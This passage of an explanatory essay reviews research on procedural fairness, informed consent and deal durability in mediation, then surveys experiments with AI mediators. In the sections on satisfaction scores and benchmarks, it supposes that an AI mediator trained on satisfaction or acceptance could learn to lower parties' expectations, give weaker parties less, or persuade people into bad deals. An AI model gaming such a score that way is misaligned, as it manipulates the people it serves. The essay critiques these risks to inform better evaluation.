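People who thought their hearing was fair were also more likely to accept the award. Lind and his colleagues studied similar programmes in federal courts in nine states and estimated, on a common scale, how strongly each factor was associated with the decision to accept. The figure was .47 for the perceived fairness of the procedure and .20 for the size of the award. These are correlations, however, and people who had already decided to accept may have remembered the hearing as fairer than it seemed at the time.

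People may also accept a decision without keeping to it. In Tyler and Yuen Huo's survey of Californians about their dealings with the police and courts, fair treatment had a coefficient of .32 for willingness to accept a decision, but only .06 for complying with it. The link between fairness and compliance may be stronger in mediation. Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler describe a study in which Dean Pruitt and his colleagues contacted people six months after a mediation. Those who had found the process fair were more likely to have kept to the agreement, and their view of the process mattered more than how much they had liked the terms.

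In negotiations without a third party, only the negotiators themselves can make the process fair. *Procedural justice in negotiation* (Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler, 2008) reports two studies of such negotiations. In one, law students played lawyers in a contract dispute where one side's gain was mostly the other's loss. Students who felt fairly treated were more eager to recommend the deal to their client, but on average they got no more or less money. In the other study, which allowed joint gains, students who rated the process as fairer had exchanged more information, created more value together and divided it more evenly.

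Fair treatment seems to go with bigger joint gains as well as with acceptance, which is encouraging for a mediator. Perhaps people reveal more about their needs to someone who treats them well. But both studies were correlational, so it may also be that pairs who found a good deal were pleased with each other and rated the process generously.

In *Formation of Procedural Justice Judgments in Legal Negotiation*, Hollander-Blumoff (2017) studied 148 pairs of law students who negotiated a dispute between a homeowner and a contractor. Independent observers coded the negotiators' behavior in videos of 107 of the negotiations. Courtesy and respect were the strongest predictors of whether the students thought the process was fair. Students tended to rate the process as less fair when negotiators appealed to a supposedly neutral standard, such as the law. This may be because an opponent who cites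 the law sounds threatening, in which case a mediator who explains the law to both sides might not have the same effect. But if the effect extends to mediators, a mediator that tries to make people feel fairly treated has a reason not to mention their rights.

### The judge's robe

MacCoun warns that this makes people easy to manipulate. A colleague of his watched lawyers work out a settlement with a judge while their clients were absent. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that his client would refuse it because she was hoping for a proper hearing. So the judge put on his robe and staged one, letting her tell her story from the witness chair in an otherwise empty courtroom. She then agreed to the settlement the lawyers had already negotiated. An insurance executive also asked MacCoun how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their offers.

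He compares this to what the sociologist Erving Goffman called "cooling the mark out", in which a con artist helps the victim accept the loss and go home quietly. Critics of procedural justice research worry that authorities can offer people respect and a hearing as an easy substitute for a fair share.

The risk is probably greatest for weak parties. According to *The Relationship Between Justice and Status in Dispute Resolution*, respectful treatment matters most to people who feel vulnerable or think they have lower status than the other side, while people who are confident of their status care mainly about the result. In the river dispute, a mediator might therefore get the farmers to agree by listening to them respectfully, but would have to give the city water to get its agreement.

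Defenders of the research point out that some disputes have no result that everyone will like. In a dry year somebody gets less water than they need, and it is better if they can accept this without hating their neighbours. MacCoun agrees that fair procedures help people cooperate when resources are scarce, and he notes that many psychologists think adjusting to what you can't change is healthy. If courtesy usually led people into bad deals, the students who felt well treated should also have come away with less money, but Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler found that they didn't.

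That finding is only partly reassuring, because the students were bargaining with each other, without a third party like the judge trying to persuade them to accept a settlement. It also isn't evidence about whether people ought to accept a deal. Tyler has said that his model "does not address normative issues" of this kind.

A good process can't make people accept every outcome. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and David Houston, people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair however well the court had run the trial. Farmers who are sure that the river is theirs by right may likewise think an equal split is unfair, even after a well-run mediation.

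MacCoun suggests that researchers can study the problem without first deciding which results are fair, by comparing what people think determined the result with what actually did. The woman in the witness chair may have thought that her testimony mattered, but it had no effect on the terms.

### What a party has to know, and be free to do

A party can sign a deal without giving informed consent, which means that the party understands the deal, knows what will probably happen without it and can refuse without being punished. Professional codes for mediators require something similar under the name of self-determination, but it is harder to achieve for some parties than for others.

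The desperate farmers who sign for 10 units may be fully informed and right to sign, because they would otherwise get nothing. Their consent gives the city permission to use the other 90 units, but it is not evidence that the division is fair. If the city made them desperate by illegally blocking their canal, even the permission is doubtful, and courts can set aside a contract that someone signed under duress. A mediator therefore needs to ask what a party's fallback is and why it is so bad. The farmers also need to know about any better option, such as an emergency water fund or a court that would probably rule for them.

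Having a lawyer does not guarantee that a party is informed, as the woman in the courtroom shows. A mediator can ask each party to explain in its own words what it is giving up and what the deal would mean in a drought. If the answer is wrong, the mediator can stop and suggest independent advice. It is riskier for the mediator to give that advice, because the other side may reasonably conclude that the mediator has become an advocate. Under Minnesota law, a mediated settlement is binding only if the document says so and states that the parties received certain written warnings. These include warnings that the mediator has no duty to protect their interests and that they should see a lawyer if they are unsure of their rights. Such warnings are less useful to a farmer who can't afford a lawyer than to a city with a legal department.

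Time pressure can make consent less free even for people who know the facts. The law professor Nancy Welsh proposed in 2001 that agreements from court mediation should become binding only after three days, so that parties could change their minds. This delay would help someone who signed late at night because everyone was tired, but not farmers whose crop is dying while they wait. A temporary deal would help them more. If the city and the farmers first agree to release 10 units each, the farmers can take advice on the permanent division without losing the harvest.

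People also need to be able to raise what matters to them. Stulberg and Press, in *Variations on a Theme by Sander*, recall that protesters in the 1960s were often taken to court on charges such as trespassing, with no chance to discuss what they were protesting about. Mediators entered disputes over schools, policing and prisons partly to give people that chance. If a water mediation let the farmers talk only about water volumes when they were worried about losing their villages, it would repeat the courts' mistake, even if it gave them unlimited time to speak.

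### When an AI runs the process

An AI mediator can easily provide some parts of a fair process, such as listening for as long as anyone wants to talk, in many languages, and staying polite. *The Impact of Online Dispute Resolution on Judicial Outcomes in India* describes a randomised trial of chatbots on an online platform for Lok Adalats, community-based legal forums. The chatbots made users more engaged, and cases took no longer to resolve. But greater engagement doesn't mean that what users typed influenced how their cases ended.

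The most direct evidence about AI mediation and perceived fairness comes from an online experiment with 1,000 people in South Korea. *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (Park, 2026) studied court-attached mediation and separated two jobs an AI could do, running the conversation as a chatbot and writing the settlement proposal. Participants were sceptical of AI mediation at first but much less so after going through the process and reading the proposal. They judged the AI's proposals significantly fairer and more accurate than those written by people.

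*Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025), an earlier summary of the experiment, reports that neither the chatbot nor the AI-written proposals significantly affected people's willingness to accept the plan or their satisfaction with the process. Park's later summary adds that perceptions of fairness and accuracy fully accounted for the link between AI-written proposals and acceptance. These findings are compatible, because people who thought a plan was fair were more inclined to accept it, but the AI's advantage in perceived fairness may have been too small to clearly change overall acceptance.

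Explaining the general rules behind the process made people rate the proposal as more accurate and accept it more readily, but only when a chatbot had mediated. Explaining the particular case backfired when a person had written the proposal. A builder who cared only about acceptance might therefore leave out explanations of the particular case wherever they put people off. But parties need that kind of explanation to give informed consent, since the farmers can't learn from the general rules why they are getting 45 units.

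Higher ratings also don't show that the AI's proposals were fairer. People may trust a computer's figure because it looks precise. If so, AI-written proposals could be riskier than human ones for a badly advised party.

If Lind and Tyler are right, people value courtesy because it shows them where they stand with others. A busy official who spends an hour with a farmer shows that the farmer matters, but a language model would be just as patient with anyone, so its patience is little evidence of how the water ministry regards him. If he feels respected anyway, the model's builders have found an easy way to do what the judge did with his robe.

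An auditor can carry out MacCoun's comparison directly, at least when the mediator is software. The auditor can run the same mediation many times, with and without the farmers' account of their needs, and see whether the proposal changes. If it stays the same even when they report something important, such as a failed well, hearing them had no effect. The auditor can also swap the parties' names to check whether the system treats them alike. Passing these tests would give the parties a reason to respect the process that doesn't depend on how it made them feel.

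The parties would still need to know what they were agreeing to. Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a mediator named Sankary who asked ChatGPT what figure to propose after a landlord and a tenant reached an impasse. It recommended $275,000, which he thought was more than the tenant would pay. Without revealing the figure, he asked the lawyers whether their clients would accept it if the talks failed. Both sides agreed, resumed negotiating and settled at $270,000. They were still satisfied when they learned what ChatGPT had recommended.

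The clients kept control of the decision only because they settled. Otherwise, the chatbot would in effect have been their arbitrator. Both sides had lawyers and accepted the arrangement before they knew the result, so it resembles the villages' coin toss. But everyone understands the odds of a coin toss. Two villages that made the same bargain over a well would need to know what the mediator had told the chatbot about each of them, and that it might have given a different answer if asked again.

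## Do acceptance and satisfaction show that a deal is good?

The landlord and the tenant who settled at $270,000 were both satisfied, and they knew their own affairs better than any outsider did. It is reasonable to ask whether a mediator should aim for anything more. AI developers who think acceptance or satisfaction is enough can score a mediator by counting signed agreements, or by asking the parties afterwards how happy they are.

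### The case for acceptance

The best argument for aiming for acceptance is that a signature is evidence that doesn't depend on the mediator's estimates of the parties' fallbacks and preferences, which may be wrong. If the farmers understand a deal and are free to refuse it, their signature shows that they prefer it to their fallback. That preference reflects everything they care about, including things they never told the mediator.

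Deferring to the parties' consent also respects the people who will live with the result. If divorce clients knowingly settle for less than a court would award, a mediator that blocked the deal would replace their judgment with its builders'.

A deal has no effect unless the parties accept it. The farmers who walked out over an equal split got no water. *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements* (Druckman and Albin, 2011) describes two versions of the worry that pursuing fairness can leave the parties worse off. Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri argued that people ending a civil war should strike whatever bargain brings peace and leave justice for later. Max Bazerman and Margaret Neale warned that negotiators who worry about fairness can end up with deals that are worse for both sides.

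These are good reasons for leaving the decision to the parties, which a mediator has to do anyway, but weaker reasons for thinking the deal is good. When the farmers' fallback is zero, their signature shows only that their share is worth more to them than nothing. They would sign for 10, 50 or 66 units of water, so a builder can't tell from the signature which of these the mediator should have proposed. The signature also shows nothing about the fishing village, which was never asked to sign.

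When people say that the parties "accepted" a deal, they may mean that the parties signed it, are satisfied with it, are well served by it or will keep to it. A deal serves a party well if it secures most of what that party could realistically have got, including some of any joint gains. Farmers who expected nothing may be delighted with 10 units, although the deal serves them badly. Farmers who hoped for 80 and got 60 may grumble for years, even though the deal serves them well. Farmers who are happy with 50 units today may ignore the deal once they have dug a canal. Some parties are unhappy with a deal even as they sign it, and language models playing disputants have done the same in experiments.

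### What a satisfaction score measures

The Subjective Value Inventory is a standard questionnaire in negotiation research for measuring how people feel about a deal. *What do people value when they negotiate?* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2006) introduced it and called these feelings subjective value.

They began by asking 103 people what had mattered to them in two of their own recent negotiations, one in business and one in private life. The group included students, members of the public from around Boston, and union and management negotiators. Their answers fell into 20 categories, from price and delivery time to saving face and religious concerns. Half the participants listed nothing about the terms of the deal. Those who mentioned the terms rated them no more important than the other things they listed.

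The researchers then wrote two examples from each category on cards and asked 15 negotiation specialists to sort the 40 cards into piles. They rated two cards as more similar if more specialists had put them in the same pile. The cards formed four clusters, which became the four factors of the questionnaire. The researchers drafted 66 questions, used the answers of 141 students to pick the best four for each factor, and checked the result on another 272.

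| Factor | One of its four questions, in brief |
|---|---|
| Feelings about the outcome | Are you satisfied with the balance between your result and the other side's? |
| Feelings about the self | Did you lose face? |
| Feelings about the process | Did the other side listen to your concerns? |
| Feelings about the relationship | Do you trust the other side more now? |

People answer each question on a scale from 1 to 7. The inventory also has questions about whether the process was fair and whether the terms fit common standards. But the answers record what a party believes, and someone can be very pleased with a deal that is unfair in their favour.

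To test the inventory, Curhan and colleagues had 104 business students negotiate the sale of recycling equipment. Every possible deal was worth a known number of points to each side, so the researchers could compare how well the students had done with how they felt. The correlation between points and feelings about the outcome was .25, so points accounted for about 6% of the variation in those feelings. Points had no significant correlation with the other three factors or with the total score. A builder who sees a high satisfaction score therefore learns very little about how well that party did in the deal.

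The score was much better at predicting whether people wanted to work together again. At the end of the course, the students rated their past opponents as possible teammates for a graded exercise. Students with higher subjective value rated their opponents higher, while the points they had won made almost no difference.

In a later study, *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009) measured how employees felt about the negotiation over their job offer and surveyed them again after a year. Those who felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their job, and were less inclined to leave. The economic value of their deal had no apparent effect on any of these.

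This finding compares feelings at one time with feelings at another. An employer who treats people well during a negotiation probably also treats them well afterwards, so the negotiation may have contributed little to the later feelings. People who intend to stay in a job may also end up leaving it. If the new employees had negotiated badly, many would never have found out, because they didn't know what the employer would have paid.

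There is more direct evidence that good feelings are useful for neighbours on a river. In *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), a laboratory study with two rounds of negotiation, people who felt better after the first round did better in the second, both individually and jointly, even when the researchers controlled for their economic results in the first. But MIT Sloan reports that when Curhan and William Becker studied people who negotiated with a series of different counterparts, good feelings from one negotiation usually led to a bad result in the next. The farmers and the city will face each other again every year, so their case is closer to the first study, and a mediator has good reason to care whether they part on friendly terms. It should treat this goodwill as one benefit of a deal and assess what the deal gives each side separately.

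### How people come to like a poor deal

People judge a result partly by comparing it with what they expected. In the recycling exercise, students' satisfaction with the outcome had a correlation of .76 with how far it exceeded their expectations, three times its correlation with points. Some of that gap is probably an artefact, because students reported both their expectations and their feelings after the negotiation, and someone in a good mood will answer both questions more positively. But experiments that changed people's expectations support the same conclusion. Negotiators who set themselves a higher target tend to win more but be less satisfied with the result.

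A mediator scored on satisfaction could therefore improve its score by lowering expectations. If it tells the farmers at the start that they will be lucky to get 5 units, they may be pleased with 10. Honest mediators also lower unrealistic expectations, as Stulberg's did with the union that wanted more holiday. It matters whether the mediator's warning is true, but a satisfaction score doesn't measure that.

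Low expectations are also more common among people who already have less. Elijah Wee found that applicants from less privileged backgrounds tend to expect less in salary negotiations, and that the gap effectively disappears once they have a strong offer from another firm (Foster School of Business, *The Outside Offer That Can Level the Playing Field for Job Seekers*). A village that has always received water last may also expect little and be easy to satisfy. If so, a mediator trained on satisfaction scores could learn to give the village less.

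Some people knowingly trade money for other things, and not all of them are victims. In a survey of 149 employees described by strategy+business, the most competitive negotiators won the largest raises, but people who cooperated and took benefits instead of some of the pay felt better about the outcome. The cooperative employees may have made the choice they wanted, but their scores alone wouldn't show whether they had simply asked for too little.

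A mistaken belief about the other side can also make a poor deal look good. Most negotiators start by assuming that whatever the other side wants must be bad for them, which researchers call the fixed-pie belief. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, tested whether such misjudgments are a main reason people settle for a compromise when a deal better for both sides is available.

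Suppose the farmers and the city also have to choose a month for the reservoir's main release. Both want June, the farmers because of their crops and the city because its tanks run low by then. But after years of opposing each other, each assumes the other wants August, so they compromise on July. If June would have been worth 10 more than July to each of them, each has lost 10. Yet both may leave pleased, believing they talked the other side out of August.

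*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) combined the results of 32 experiments on agreements that are worse for both people than another available deal. Such agreements were common, and some people made them even after realising that their interests were compatible. The experiments are strong evidence that people's acceptance of a deal doesn't show that it is efficient.

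These agreements are weaker evidence against satisfaction scores, because Thompson and Hrebec concluded that they leave both parties less satisfied as well as poorer. But a lower score is a useful warning only to someone who knows how the parties would have rated the better deal. If the farmers rate the July release 5 out of 7, neither they nor the mediator can tell that they would have rated a June release 6.

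An AI mediator that interviews both sides in private could find out about June by asking each side which month it prefers. A system that earns the same score for any signed deal gains nothing by asking, so its builder should also score it on the joint gains it finds. This is easy in a practice dispute where the builder has set the preferences, because the best available deal is known. In a real dispute, the mediator can at least check each issue for options that both sides like better before it lets them sign.

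### Why signed deals fail

A defender of aiming for acceptance could reply that people who are badly served will eventually notice and stop complying, so a builder could count only the deals that last as successes.

Most of the evidence on how long deals last comes from wars. In *Committing to Peace*, Walter (2002) found that only a third of the negotiations to end civil wars between 1940 and 1992 led to a settlement that the parties carried out. The fighters almost always went back to war unless an outsider enforced or verified the peace. This makes it hard to judge a deal's terms by how long it lasts, because a well-enforced mediocre deal may outlast an excellent one that nobody enforces.

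Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, examined international crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that mediators help the parties reach a mutually satisfying deal in the short run, but that these deals tend to be less durable than those the parties reach by themselves. He thinks this happens because a mediator can create artificial incentives to sign, which disappear once the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change.

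Mediated talks go better at first, but the deals they produce fail more often later. One possible reason is that mediation leads to deals in conflicts that would otherwise have had none, and these extra deals are likely to be fragile. The average mediated deal would then be less durable even if mediators didn't weaken any deals. This explanation is harder to dismiss than the idea that mediators get the hardest cases, which would explain the later failures but not the better start.

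Beardsley (2013), in *Using the Right Tool for the Job*, illustrates his explanation with three peace processes that differed in how much leverage the mediators used, meaning threats and rewards:

- In Rwanda in 1993, outsiders pressed the two sides into the Arusha Accords and promised peacekeepers. The force arrived slowly and was weaker than expected, and extremist militias that had been left out of the talks went on to commit genocide.
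- In Bosnia in 1995, Richard Holbrooke pushed through the Dayton Accords while NATO was bombing Serbian positions. This stopped the killing, but in 2013 Beardsley still saw a real risk that ethnic conflict would return.
- In Aceh, Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, had no means of threatening or paying anyone. He helped the Indonesian government and the rebels reach an agreement under which the rebel movement became a legitimate political actor.

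Aceh is an encouraging example for a mediator with no power, but a tsunami and the army's recent gains had already made both sides more willing to settle. Beardsley advises using leverage mainly to stop mass killing, and otherwise waiting until the parties want a deal for their own reasons. He chose his three cases to illustrate a theory, so they can't prove it, but his mechanism is easy to reproduce in the river example.

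Suppose the farmers have a canal that lets them take 60 units of water without a deal, and the mediator proposes 50 units each. They would refuse. The water ministry then offers them a yearly payment, worth as much to them as 15 units, if they sign. The deal is now worth 65 to the farmers, so they sign it and may well be satisfied. Five years later a new minister cancels the payment. The deal is now worth less to the farmers than the canal, so they reopen it. A mediator can get the parties to sign by making the deal better than their fallback on the day, but they will keep it only as long as it stays better.

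An AI mediator has no air force or aid budget of its own, but the ministry that runs it may be able to offer money or impose a plan, as the Bureau of Reclamation did on the Colorado. Before proposing a deal that depends on such support, the mediator should ask what each party would do if the support ended. Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *It ain't over 'til it's over* notes that many people have criticised mediators for getting a deal and then leaving others to carry it out. An AI mediator could easily follow up by asking the farmers and the city every season whether the deal is working.

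### Do fair deals last longer?

Druckman and Albin tested this on sixteen agreements to end civil wars, from Zimbabwe's in 1980 to Sierra Leone's in 1996. They scored the text of each agreement for how central four principles were to its main terms: equality, proportionality, compensation for past harm, and need. They measured success on an existing scale of 1 (failure), 2 (partial success) and 3 (success).

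The four agreements with the highest scores for equality, in Guatemala, Mozambique, Namibia and Zimbabwe, all succeeded. Of the six with the lowest scores, five failed and one partly succeeded. The correlation between equality and success was .76. For the other three principles it was close to zero, between .10 and .16.

Sixteen cases is a small sample, and the conflicts differed in much more than their agreements. Success was less likely where neighbouring states were hostile, armed groups had valuable resources to exploit, or people were likely to sabotage the peace. An index of these difficulties correlated at −.65 with success. When Druckman and Albin controlled for it, the correlation between success and all four principles together fell from .56 to .46, which is no longer significant by the usual standard. They also affected that figure by leaving out Rwanda, because its agreement was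 coerced, and by changing El Salvador from a success to a partial success. The result for equality was the same with Rwanda included. Even so, enemies who trust each other enough to sign equal terms might have kept the peace under other terms too.

In a second analysis, Albin and Druckman (2012), in *Equality Matters*, linked durability to equal treatment and equal shares, such as a share in political power, but not to equal obligations, such as both sides disarming. They also found that fairer negotiations tended to produce more equal terms, and that this accounted for the link between a fair procedure and a lasting agreement. If that holds elsewhere, a fair process helps a deal last mainly by making its terms more equal.

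An agreement can last without doing much to bring about a broader peace. In *Drivers of Durable Peace*, Wagner and Druckman (2016) returned to the same sixteen cases and scored the countries over eight years on reconciliation and on how well their security forces and governments worked. Equality had a correlation of .73 with the stability of the agreement but only .45 with this broader peace, and with so few cases the weaker correlation could be chance. Equality seemed to help indirectly, by keeping the agreement in place long enough for these other improvements to follow.

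The largest test, Druckman and Wagner's *Justice Matters* (2019), is also the most favourable to fairness. It analysed fifty peace agreements from 1957 to 2008 and found the same chain from fair procedures to fair terms to stable agreements to lasting peace. Fairness was more strongly associated with lasting peace than were various features of the conflict and its setting. These are still correlations, and *A substantive approach to peace* (2025) calls it a persistent puzzle why some settlements last and others don't. But the studies are evidence against the fear that making an agreement fair causes it to collapse.

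Equality may not do the same for a river, because sharing a government and sharing water are different problems. Druckman and Albin themselves point to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, an unusually successful treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, which relied heavily on principles other than equality. It set cuts in proportion to each country's past emissions, and gave poorer countries money and ten extra years to comply.

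Deals made with outside money can last. The Indus Waters Treaty, which India and Pakistan signed in 1960, survived two major wars before India suspended it in April 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir. The World Bank mediated the treaty and helped raise the funds for the canals and dams that Pakistan needed. Perhaps the money did less harm in this case because the canals and dams remained after the donors left. The treaty also gave each country whole rivers rather than a fixed volume of water.

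Fixed volumes are risky because rivers vary. In a model that Erik Ansink and Arjan Ruijs published in 2008, the least stable water agreements were those that guaranteed the downstream country a fixed amount. In the river example, suppose the farmers' canal can carry 40 units and the parties have signed the Nash solution for that case, 65 units for the farmers and 35 for the city. In a dry year the river holds only 70. If the city is entitled to a fixed 35, the farmers are left with 35 and would do better to break the deal and take 40 through the canal. If the deal instead gives them 65% of whatever the river holds, they get 45.5 units and have a reason to keep it.

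Suppose the mediator had refused to reward the farmers for their canal, and the parties had agreed to share the river equally in every year. In the dry year the farmers would get 35 units and would again be tempted to use the canal. The equal deal may well be fairer, but it is less durable because it gives less to the side that has an alternative. Farmers with no canal and no other water, however, might keep indefinitely to a deal that gave them 10 units. A builder who scored an AI mediator by how long its deals last would be training it to give more to whichever side could do without a deal.

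## What have experiments with AI mediators between two parties found?

In experiments with AI mediators, researchers have mainly measured whether people agree, how they feel and whether they find joint gains, because they can observe these immediately. The experiments usually end within an hour, and it takes years to find out whether a deal lasts. None of the main experiments compares the final division with a standard of fairness.

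The earliest work looked at single messages. For *LLMediator* (2023), a prototype built on GPT-4, the developers told the model little more than to act as a mediator and encourage a settlement, which is the simplest form of aiming for acceptance. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared what GPT-4o and human annotators wrote as the mediator's next message in 50 short, invented disputes. Raters who didn't know which was which judged the AI's message at least as good in 84% of the disputes. But neither the annotators nor the raters had mediation experience, and the invented parties couldn't accept or refuse anything.

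In one of these disputes, A asks B to delete a picture of A from social media, and B refuses and makes fun of A. The human annotator told B to delete the picture, saying that keeping it without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that both would find funny, and the rater preferred GPT-4o's message. Its suggestion may well be the better way to calm a quarrel. But if the annotator was right about the law, A could settle without learning of the right to have the picture removed.

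### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch tested an AI mediator in live, role-played disputes between a buyer and a seller. The buyer has ordered a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller believes the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies. The sellers were 164 people recruited online. GPT-4o always played the buyer, because many human buyers stay calm and the researchers wanted disputes that needed a mediator.

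Each seller first divided 100 points among the issues, giving an average of 39 to avoiding a refund and 30 to getting the buyer's review removed. The AI buyer had 57 points for a full refund and 14 for keeping its review up. Both sides can therefore gain by trading a full refund for the removal of the review. This trade gives the buyer 57 points on these two issues and the average seller about 30, compared with 42.5 and about 19 if they agree on a partial refund and the review stays up.

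The researchers gave the human and AI mediators nearly the same instructions. Both were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, step in over insults, deadlock, misunderstandings or unreasonable demands, and help the parties find agreements that were good for both. The researchers also told the AI to be neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. The human mediators were novices who earned a bonus only if the parties agreed, and a bigger one if the deal captured more of the possible joint gains. Both kinds of mediator were therefore working towards acceptance and joint gains, and the researchers asked neither to make the division fair.

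The mediators could see how many points each side had assigned to each issue. In a real dispute, a mediator would have to find out how much each issue matters to each side.

| Mediator | Disputes | Deals | Impasses | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 29 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 27 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Novice human | 50 | 21 | 29 | 58.0% |

The AI had the lowest impasse rate, but differences at least this large would appear about half the time even if the type of mediator had no effect (p = .53). The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The counts are compatible with the AI lowering the impasse rate by about 30 percentage points compared with novices, or raising it by about 8.

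About half of the disputes ended in an impasse, although sellers who walked away lost their whole bonus of up to $3. Everyone scored zero without a deal, so any deal that gave the seller points was worth more to them than none. It seems many people would rather lose a few dollars than give in to a customer who annoys them. Farmers might be more careful when their crop is at stake, or they might be much angrier, and an experiment with a $3 bonus can't show which.

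The AI mediator seemed to calm the sellers. Another language model scored the negative emotion in their messages from 0 to 1, and the score fell from 0.24 before the mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. Novice mediators produced no significant fall. But the score combines anger, fear and sadness. When people rated a sample of the messages, the model's scores correlated moderately with theirs for anger (.58) but hardly at all for sadness (.10) or fear (.03), so the result is best read as being about anger.

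The clearest difference was that the AI proposed a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the novices, although it sent only slightly more messages per dispute (7.1 compared with 6.2). The AI offered specific packages, such as a full refund for returning the jersey, with both sides updating their reviews, while one novice told the parties that both would have to compromise.

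The evidence that suggestions like these produced the expected joint gains is weaker. The AI's advantage over the novices grew as the parties' priorities differed more. This pattern was statistically significant for the seller's points (p = .04) but not for the buyer's (p = .16), and it narrowly missed significance for their combined points (p = .056). An impasse counted as zero points, so higher scores could come from better deals or just from more deals. The analysis also left out disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that the AI was better than having no mediator.

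Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may naturally tend to propose solutions, as many business mediators do, instead of only helping people talk. The parties can still refuse, but if most of the ideas come from the mediator, it strongly influences which deals they consider. That influence matters if the aim is a fair procedure, but the experiment did not measure whether the procedure was fair.

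### Does acting like an AI make a mediator better?

An earlier experiment also measured satisfaction, but no AI took part in the mediation. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues had pairs of people argue over the same jersey while a novice third person mediated. They then asked GPT-4o where it would have stepped in during the 98 conversations.

In the half of the disputes where the novice's timing was closest to the model's, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half. The parties in those disputes also gave higher ratings on all four factors of the Subjective Value Inventory than parties in the other half. Hale and colleagues conclude that novices who mediate more like a language model get better results.

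Easy disputes could also produce this pattern. When two people are getting along, neither a novice nor a model has much reason to speak, so their timing matches, and the dispute ends well anyway. The same researchers had already found that GPT-4 judged intervention less necessary in disputes that people went on to resolve. But when they compared the reasons for intervening and left out disputes in which the novice never spoke, they again found fewer impasses where the novice and the model agreed. Easy disputes therefore may not explain the whole pattern. A direct test would let an AI mediate between two people and ask them how they feel about the result. Hale and Gratch had an AI mediate, but the buyer was also an AI, and they reported no satisfaction scores.

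### When a language model plays everyone

Most real mediations are confidential, and experiments with people are slow and expensive. Some researchers therefore simulate the parties as well as the mediator.

The largest of these projects is AgentMediation, described in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used it to generate over 14,000 mediations from 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. The simulated mediator receives the facts and drafts a proposal with its legal basis. The parties then bargain for up to five rounds, and the mediator writes a final proposal.

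Each party says whether it accepts, and the mediation counts as a success only if all of them do. The parties also rate their own satisfaction. A language model acting as an outside judge rates their consensus on the key issues and how likely they are to end up in court. The success rate corresponds to the aim of acceptance, and the satisfaction score corresponds to the more demanding version of that aim. None of the four measures shows whether the terms are fair.

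In some runs, the researchers had a language model rewrite the case description to add or strengthen one cause of conflict, such as competition for a resource. In others, they told the parties how to behave.

| Change to the cases | Success | Satisfaction (0–100) | Consensus (0–100) | Risk of going to court (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 54.8 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| Stronger resource conflict | 47% | 37.2 | 49.5 | 51.0 |
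| Stronger information conflict | 53% | 37.6 | 51.0 | 45.0 |
| All parties competing | 11% | 35.0 | 33.0 | 64.0 |
| All parties accommodating | 97% | 53.4 | 75.5 | 16.8 |
| All parties collaborating | 99% | 61.1 | 76.3 | 19.0 |

Much of the drop in success rates for resource conflicts may come simply from writing more conflict into the case, so the low figures may be less discouraging for a river mediator than they look. Even cases with an added outside cause, such as a natural disaster or a change of policy, succeeded only 68% of the time. Resource conflicts did only slightly worse than conflicts over information, and misconduct cases did worse than both, at 36%.

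The parties' behavior made a bigger difference. In a separate run with 100 cases, the success rate was 55% with resource conflict added, 90% when the parties were also collaborating and 1% when they were also competing. This fits what mediators say about willing parties, but an AI mediator can't instruct real farmers to collaborate. The simulated parties may also exaggerate the roles they receive. Chen and colleagues note that their results match established theories of conflict, but the models' training text probably includes those theories, so the match is weak evidence about people.

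The results for accommodating parties, who put the other side's interests ahead of their own, are the most relevant to the choice of aim. They nearly always accepted, and they had more consensus and less risk of going to court than parties without instructions, but they were slightly less satisfied. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly while their own needs go unmet. Measuring only acceptance would give the mediator a score of 97% and miss this problem.

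One would expect this from people who give in too easily, but the evidence for it is not very solid. When the researchers repeated the simulation with a different language model, GLM-4-Plus, accommodating parties were slightly more satisfied than parties without instructions (68.0 compared with 66.9). Satisfaction is also the hardest outcome to judge from a transcript. Legal experts who rated the parties' satisfaction in 50 cases agreed only modestly, with a kappa of .34 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), compared with .61 for the risk of going to court.

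AgentMediation also tested the mediator's legal knowledge. Its default model cited 30% of the legal provisions that human experts had listed when given only the case, and 36% when it also had a legal search tool. Other citations may also be valid, but a mediator that misses most of the relevant provisions is a poor source of legal information for a farmer who can't afford a lawyer.

Some of these gaps may close as models improve, since the models in AgentMediation are now old. The choice of measures is a separate problem, and a newer benchmark, *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses similar ones. It contains 972 mediations reconstructed from Chinese casebooks, 15.9% of them about estates and land. It scores a mediator by how often and how quickly simulated parties settle, and how far each party's attitude shifts during the talks.

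Scoring the shift is useful because two disputes can end in the same agreement after very different conversations, but it also rewards persuasion. One of the benchmark's eleven strategies, taken from manuals for Chinese mediators, is strategic ambiguity, as when a mediator tells a young couple not to dwell on who is right. That may be sensible in a marriage, but if a mining company has polluted a village's well, steering the villagers away from the question of who is right could lead them to accept a bad deal and still earn the mediator a high score.

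### Good messages without more agreement

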